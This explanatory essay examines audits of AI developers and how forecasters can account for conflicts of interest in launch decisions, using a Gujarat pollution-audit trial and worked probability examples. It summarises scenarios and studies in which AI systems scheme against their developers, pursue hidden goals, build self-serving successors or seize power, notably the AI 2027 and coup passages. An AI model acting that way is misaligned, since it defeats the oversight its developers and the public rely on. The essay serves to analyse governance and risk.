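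Anthropic has let six METR researchers work inside the company with the same access as employees. This is the only part of Amodei's plan for slowing the industry that Anthropic has committed to regardless of what its rivals do. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, or almost 900 for each researcher. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." His company sells security services and would presumably benefit if firms bought more of them, but his point about numbers is hard to dispute. He compared the team with the resident examiners at large banks, who are far more numerous and have decades of practice behind them. Bank examiners also work for the state, so a bank can't remove them.

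### Audits by law and by promise

In September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for each company to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board safety committee. The Associated Press described it as self-policing in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dislikes its auditor's findings can presumably look for another auditor.

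Illinois's SB 315, which OpenAI endorsed after abandoning the liability shield, would require outside audits of the largest developers, including those that would never have volunteered. But these developers can still prefer a lenient auditor, so the effect of compulsory audits depends heavily on who hires the auditor.

Two Californian bills dealt with the auditors themselves. One of them, SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI systems. The attorney general could have withdrawn the licence of any body that lost its independence from the industry. A certificate would have given a developer a better defence if someone sued over an injury. But developers would have chosen which body to approach, so one that often refused certificates might have run out of customers. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks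 likewise chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many of the ratings turned out to be far too generous.

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, let the public report auditors' misconduct, and set rules meant to keep auditors independent of the companies they examined. A public register would make a dishonest auditor easier to catch, but whether a company rehired an auditor would still depend on whether it liked the last report.

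METR avoids that problem by taking no fees, but donations could not pay for thorough yearly audits of every large developer. If companies have to fund the audits, someone else can still choose the auditors.

### The Gujarat trial

The Indian state of Gujarat has long required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's regulator to change these rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

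At those factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technicians'.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for soot and dust, but back-checks put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were making up readings instead of taking them. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied.

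Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly when the factory was not choosing and paying them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The auditors evidently knew how to measure the pollution, so their inaccurate reports were not sincere mistakes. Changing their incentives removed most of the misreporting.

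The factories also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the middle to about the 42nd percentile. The improvement was modest, but it came from changing the auditors' terms without changing the pollution limits. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, including closure, for them.

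The researchers changed several things at once, so the trial can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and back-checks. But the combination worked on real companies with money at stake. There has been no comparable trial of checks on AI companies.

| Check | Who chooses the checker | Financial tie to the company | What the checker sees | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
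| Anthropic's trust | Existing trustees | No shares | Advance notice of certain major actions | Only through the directors it elects |
| OpenAI's safety committee | The foundation's board | The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI | Briefings from the company's leaders | Can halt a release |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic invited it | No fees, but free use of models | Internal data and staff interviews | None |
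| Gujarat's reformed audits | Random assignment | Flat fee from a central fund | The factory's emissions, with back-checks | The regulator could close a factory |

### What carries over to AI

Central payment of evaluators would be easy to copy. Governments could charge each large developer a fee in proportion to its spending on computing power, and a public body could use the money to hire evaluators. The companies would still pay for the evaluations, but no evaluator would depend on the company it had just examined for its next contract.

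Random assignment needs a large enough pool of qualified auditors. If only three groups can examine a frontier model properly, each company will soon know all of them well, and an auditor that upsets a developer will audit it again within a year or two. Steady public funding might enlarge the pool. Until it does, rotating auditors would probably achieve most of what random assignment could.

Back-checks would work for the parts of an audit that have a right answer. A second team can repeat a test of whether a model breaks into a computer network, or whether the company's monitors notice when it does. Researchers can also plant a fault and see which auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's inner workings and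 training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as an ordinary customer can, failed. Four teams are a small sample, but the result suggests that an auditor's access may matter as much as its independence.

In Gujarat, a technician could return to a chimney within weeks and show that an auditor had lied. Nobody can check an estimate of a model's overall danger this way, so nobody can pay AI auditors for accuracy on the question that matters most. Suppose one auditor puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% and another at 20%. If the company launches the model and nothing happens, the first auditor thought this 98% likely and the second 80% likely, so the outcome is little evidence of which judged better. If a catastrophe does happen, it may be too late to reward the better judge.

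Honest mistakes would also be harder to remove than dishonest readings. Gujarat's auditors knew the truth and hid it. An AI evaluator may sincerely misread ambiguous results, much as forensic experts who thought the prosecution had hired them gave the same offenders higher risk scores than experts who thought the defense had. Random assignment should still help, because an evaluator who doesn't owe the job to either side has less reason to favor one. But evaluators from the same small field could share a bias whoever paid them, and a back-check by a colleague would then confirm the error.

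More checking may achieve little if it is poorly targeted. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of inspections at a random group of factories in Gujarat and found that compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits were random, whereas the regulator's staff had been fairly good at guessing which factories were the worst offenders. Evaluators with limited time would similarly do better to concentrate on the few models and training runs that look most dangerous than to audit everything lightly.

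The factories cut their pollution because an honest report could get them closed. OpenAI's safety committee has a comparable power over launches, but most outsiders who might report honestly on a model can only give their findings to the company and hope it acts on them.

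## Putting conflicts of interest into a forecast

Forecasts of a singularity usually give dates for technical advances and a probability of catastrophe. That probability depends partly on whether the people in charge will launch a system they ought to hold back, but forecasters seldom estimate the likelihood of that separately. Some include private interests in a narrative scenario without quantifying their effect, while others calculate probabilities without considering those interests.

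### A vote of six to four

The best-known story is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who risked his OpenAI shares, published with colleagues in 2025. It is meant as a prediction, not a recommendation. In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates its own research and by September 2027 has a system, Agent-4, that does AI research better than any human. Staff then find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. The safety team wants to shelve it, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

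After a whistleblower goes to the press, the White House sets up an oversight committee of company leaders and government officials. In one of the story's two endings, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, and humanity dies out.

Private interests appear throughout the story. Technology industry leaders advise the President against nationalising OpenBrain. The company fears that staff who sympathise with AI safety might blow the whistle, so it sidelines or fires them, which is a selection effect. Before the vote, the chief executive "feigns neutrality" and proposes a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed. Afterwards, its leaders convince themselves too easily that a few quick fixes have worked, which looks like a belief effect. The executives and officials who make the decision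 would also lose much of their power if they slowed down.

But the story's numbers concern technology, such as a fiftyfold increase in the speed of research progress. Although one changed vote would have produced a tie, the story gives no estimate of how much the private stakes affected the vote. The main argument for continuing was the Chinese rival, which might have persuaded ten people with nothing to gain personally.

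A small bias in each member could have a larger effect on such a committee's decision. Suppose ten members vote independently and, without a private stake, each has a 50% chance of voting to continue. The chance of at least six votes to continue is then 38%. If private stakes raise each member's chance to 60%, the chance of at least six votes rises to 63%. The effect would be smaller if the members tended to vote together, for example because they had all heard the same briefing.

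A later variant, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two American competitors only a month behind. This is closer to the real industry, but it makes the effects of private stakes even harder to separate from those of rivalry, because a shorter lead gives executives more reason to hurry.

### A limit of 1% a month

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, has also published an example with numbers. *How to pace the US frontier* sets out several ways for the US government to slow AI companies down. The most ambitious is a limit on the risk each company may create. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would compare a weighted average of their estimates with the limit.

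The assessors would work from safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The developer typically writes it, and an independent party reviews it.

In the example, three companies going at full speed complete the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an AI takeover. The limit reduces this chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Spread over three companies and 18 months, a 40% risk is roughly 1% per company per month, which AI Futures Project acknowledges is "enormously high". US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, or less than one in a million for a month of continuous flying. The limit is so high because it is based on what the United States could achieve if China did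 not slow down, not on the risk a disinterested person would choose if there were no race.

The limit would also have to be lower if it slowed the companies down. If each company ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months instead of 18, the total risk would be about 60%. Keeping the total at 40% would require a limit of about 0.6% a month.

Private interests appear in this proposal only as risks. Companies would press the assessors to find their systems safe, a company could bribe the government to look the other way, and nobody could prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. The 40% figure includes no explicit adjustment for these risks.

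A forecaster could add a conflict of interest. The 75% risk at full speed, spread evenly, is about 2.5% per company per month. If pressure from the companies led the assessors to estimate the risk at a third of its true value, they would report about 0.9%, which is within the limit. On average, the companies could then continue at full speed, and the limit would have almost no effect.

One lenient assessor might be enough to get a company under the limit. If two assessors put a company's monthly risk at 1.3% and a third puts it at 0.1%, the simple average is 0.9% and the company passes. The median is 1.3%, so a rule that used the median would stop it.

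AI Futures Project also proposes a cruder rule that would require companies to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Auditors could enforce this without judging how dangerous a model was, so bias or bribery would be easier to detect.

The example doesn't explain why companies would run a 75% risk. Gan used its figures in his racing model and added a motive, the prize for coming first.

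### When the stake is control

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, centers its forecast on a private interest in controlling a country rather than in making a profit. People who seize power have always needed many helpers, such as soldiers and officials, who could refuse. Advanced AI could do the helpers' work, and it might not refuse if someone had trained it to obey a single leader. The danger is greater if the leader can hide the AI's loyalty from colleagues or keep the most capable systems from everyone else.

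*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), from Kokotajlo's group, turns this idea into a story and describes a chief executive becoming dictator as "all-too-plausible". In such a takeover the AI does what its owner wants, so a forecast that counted only disobedient AI as a catastrophe would count this outcome as a success.

A desire for power is harder to observe than a shareholding, so forecasters need to consider several versions of the story. AI Futures Project's site lists further scenarios, including ones where a president takes the chief executive's place, members of an oversight committee fight among themselves, or only some of several rival companies have power-hungry leaders.

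A coup attempt could also make an AI takeover more likely. A participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust the AI with that power, and cannot easily use other people to control it. If the AI has goals of its own, it may keep the power for itself. Suppose that the chance of an AI takeover is 10% if nobody attempts a coup and 30% if somebody does, and that the chance of an attempt is one in ten. The overall chance of an AI takeover is then 12%, while a forecaster who ignored coup attempts would say 10%.

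### From a stake to a probability

A forecaster can start to account for private interests in a launch by listing the people who will decide whether to go ahead and the people who could stop them. People without formal authority may belong on the list. In *AI 2027*, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up after employees protest, so the list for that scenario would include the employees.

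The next step is to list what each person would gain or lose from a launch, a delay and a cancellation, including power and reputation as well as money. The threshold rule for a single decider then converts these stakes into the highest risk that a self-interested person would accept. This estimate will usually be a wide range.

The forecaster also needs a threshold of acceptable risk for comparison, set by someone with no stake in the technology. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicine commonly define acceptable risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. If no agency has set a figure for an AI system, the forecaster has to choose one and justify it.

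The deciders' own estimates of the danger then need correcting for bias. It is easier to do this with odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If b is the factor by which a private stake shrinks the odds, then

corrected odds = b × stated odds

Suppose an owner puts the danger at 5% and b is 3. Her odds are 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 3 gives 3 to 19, or a probability of about 14%. The same correction raises a stated risk of 20% to about 43%. Multiplying the probability instead of the odds would turn a stated risk of 40% into an impossible 120%.

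Nobody has measured b for AI developers, and the factor of 1.6 from the 1993 lawsuit experiment may not apply to them. A forecaster should therefore try several values, including 1, which means no bias.

A forecaster predicting whether the owner will launch should use her uncorrected private estimate of the danger, because her decision depends on what she believes. The corrected estimate is a better guide to what happens after the launch, which depends on the true danger. If she says 2% in public but believes 5%, the forecaster has to allow for this reporting effect before making either prediction.

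A biased company may still know more than unbiased outsiders. Suppose outsiders put the danger at 10% and the company puts it at 2%. Tripling the company's odds to correct for bias raises its estimate to 5.8%. A forecaster who gives the corrected estimate and the outsiders' estimate equal weight, by taking the geometric mean of their odds, arrives at 7.6%. But if the company would have said 2% whatever its tests found, its estimate contains no information, and the forecaster should stay at 10%.

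Some institutions could make the correction smaller. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a dedicated team, separate from the people who manage the risks, should estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development, and that a board of technical experts should have legal authority to refuse the next step. The team would still work for the project and might want it to succeed, so a forecaster should not assume that its estimates are unbiased.

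The forecast must then include the probability that a check will stop a dangerous launch. Someone has to notice the danger, want to stop the launch, have the authority to do so, and keep that authority long enough to use it. Even if each of these four steps has an 84% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeeded, the check works only about half the time.

The legal details of a check can greatly change this probability. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares two companies' proposals for federal law. Under OpenAI's proposal, an evaluator could not block a model's deployment, while under Anthropic's, the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. An evaluator without the power to block might still embarrass a company into waiting, but a forecaster should estimate the chance of that separately,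 and it is probably lower.

The last step is to calculate the outcome with the private stakes and again without them, keeping everything else the same, including the rivals. A forecaster who compared a greedy owner in a race with a disinterested owner who has no competitors would attribute the effects of the race to greed.

### An invented launch

Suppose a company has built a system and nobody is sure how dangerous it is. The true risk of catastrophe at launch is 2% with a probability of 0.4, 10% with a probability of 0.4, and 40% with a probability of 0.2. A disinterested person would launch only if the risk were below 5%. The owner would accept any risk below 20%, and her stake also leads her to underestimate the odds of catastrophe by a factor of three. A true risk of 10% therefore looks to her like 3.6%, and a true risk of 40% looks like 18%.

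| Decision-maker | True risks at which the launch goes ahead | Overall chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Disinterested threshold, accurate estimate | 2% | 0.8% |
| Owner's threshold, accurate estimate | 2% and 10% | 4.8% |
| Disinterested threshold, biased estimate | 2% and 10% | 4.8% |
| Owner's threshold, biased estimate | 2%, 10% and 40% | 12.8% |
| The same owner, with a check that works half the time | 2% always; 10% and 40% half the time | 6.8% |

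The first figure is 0.4 × 2%. Launching at a true risk of 10% adds 0.4 × 10%, or 4 percentage points, and launching at 40% adds 0.2 × 40%, or another 8. The check stops half of the launches whose true risk is above 5%, so it removes 6 of those 12 points.

Either fault alone adds 4 points, but together they add 12, because an owner with only one fault would still refuse to launch at a true risk of 40%. Fixing either fault therefore removes 8 of the 12 points, so a reformer could choose whichever was easier to fix. The check would have to work two-thirds of the time to remove as many.

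The check would also do less good if the people running it relied on the owner's evidence and came to share her bias. They would estimate a true risk of 10% at 3.6% and allow the launch. If they still stopped half the launches with a true risk of 40%, the overall chance of catastrophe would be 8.8%.

The example leaves out the harm done by delay. The disinterested decision-maker holds the system back 60% of the time, and people who might have benefited from it lose out. The owner with both faults launches in those cases too, when the risk of catastrophe averages 20%. Anyone who thought an earlier launch was worth that risk would prefer her decisions. Most people presumably would not, but the table does not establish that they are right.

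### Changing the assumptions

Small changes in the assumptions abruptly alter some of these results. If the owner's threshold is 18% instead of 20%, she refuses to launch at a true risk of 40%, and the overall chance of catastrophe falls from 12.8% to 4.8%. The same happens if her bias divides the odds by 2.5 instead of 3. If it divides them by only 1.6, the bias doesn't change any of the decisions.

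The sudden jumps occur because the example allows only three levels of risk. If the true risk is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and 50%, the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.25% with neither fault, 4% with the owner's threshold alone, 1.9% with the bias alone, and 18% with both. Together, the two faults still raise that chance by much more than the sum of their separate effects.

A rival can matter as much as either fault. If, in the original example, a rival launched an equally dangerous system three-quarters of the time when the company held back, the chance of catastrophe would be 9.8% even with a disinterested owner. An owner's private stake would then add only 3 percentage points to the risk, instead of 12.

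Forecasters can easily vary one assumption at a time, as Gan does with the length of the takeoff period. If the market rewards an early arrival as strongly as in his main case, the chance of catastrophe in the race is 77% when a full-speed takeoff lasts nine months and 66% when it lasts three years. Both figures assume a 75% risk at full speed, which affects the result much more than the length of the takeoff does. Forecasters should also vary assumptions together, because the example's largest effect appears only when both faults are present.

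### Ways to get the motives wrong

Forecasters can easily count one bias twice. Suppose a forecaster sets b at 3 because company staff put the odds of catastrophe at a third of what outsiders do. That gap already includes any effect of optimists choosing to join AI companies, so correcting for that effect separately would exaggerate the bias.

The same mistake can arise when a forecaster infers someone's threshold from her behaviour. If an owner launched a system whose true risk was just under 20%, she may have seen the risk accurately and had a threshold of 20%, or she may have had a threshold of about 8% and a threefold bias. A forecaster who assumed both the 20% threshold and the threefold bias would predict that she would launch at a true risk of up to 43%, which nothing in her record supports.

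Another mistake is to treat a company as one person. A forecast with a single figure called "OpenAI's threshold" would leave out the employees' part in the disputes over Sam Altman's dismissal and the liability shield. A better forecast would include estimates of what each group wants and how likely it is to prevail.

Private stakes can also delay a launch. In *AI 2027*, American companies that have fallen behind OpenBrain ask for immediate regulation to slow it down. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but not for a delayed cure might refuse any risk above 1%. He would never launch the system in the example, so the chance of catastrophe would be zero. If the forecast left out the harm from delay, he would look like the best decision-maker and his error would be missed.

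For the same reason, correcting for bias doesn't always raise the estimate. A threefold correction to the odds would turn Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% into 25% to 50%. But critics who regard such warnings as advertising would set b below 1, which would lower the estimate.

Finally, a forecaster can choose motives to fit a story he already likes. He can guard against this by writing down in advance how likely each decision would be if private stakes dominated and if they did not. For example, he might have given OpenAI a 20% chance of cancelling a model like GPT-6.1 Astra if private stakes dominated, and a 60% chance otherwise. If he began by thinking the two explanations equally likely, the cancellation should have lowered his belief that private stakes dominated from 50% to 25%. Another forecaster might choose different numbers, but they would also determine in advance how much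 he should change his mind.

### Who gains and who rules afterwards

A launch that avoids catastrophe can still go badly for most people, so a forecast needs more than two outcomes. If AI doubled a country's income, but 90% of the increase went to a small group that previously had 20% of the total, that group's income would be five and a half times as high, while everyone else's would rise by 12.5%. A forecast that reported only the doubling would leave out how unevenly the gains were shared.

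The division of the gains also affects the decision to launch. Under the simple threshold rule, which values every extra dollar equally, members of the small group would accept up to an 82% risk of death for that outcome, and everyone else would accept up to 11%. If everyone's income doubled, both thresholds would be 50%. The forecaster should therefore estimate how the gains will be shared before estimating anyone's threshold. They should also weight any promise to share by the chance that the owners will keep it, which is hard to judge if the promise is revocable.

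A forecast needs to estimate who ends up with power separately from whether humanity survives. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee slows down, and researchers eventually build a superintelligence that obeys the committee. Humanity survives, but a few executives and officials now control its future. Nobody can check the committee, which had been the check on the company. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes this concentration of power as a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending.

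In the invented launch, the owner with both faults avoids catastrophe 87.2% of the time. If a small group then has a one in ten chance of seizing lasting control, that adds an 8.7% chance of a different disaster. The half-effective check lowers this to 6.3%, but only because it stops some launches. If the company launches a safer version a year later, the danger returns. Testing whether the AI obeys its owner would not help, because a would-be dictator also needs an obedient AI.

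In *AI 2040: Plan A*, Kokotajlo's team has since described an outcome it would prefer. Rodriguez and Cox explain that in the scenario, the United States and China agree on a verified deal to prevent a runaway acceleration, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. The two countries use the years before then to make AI safe, spread its power widely and keep the process reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the essay argues that a slower pace would make power less concentrated in companies and countries and reduce the danger of losing control.

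More time would give courts, voters and rival companies a better chance to resist a seizure of power, but it would also give an ambitious government longer to prepare one. The plan requires the leaders of both countries to give up a possible route to dominance. A forecaster should therefore list presidents and party leaders among the decision-makers, each with their own stakes and thresholds, and estimate the chance that anyone could stop them.
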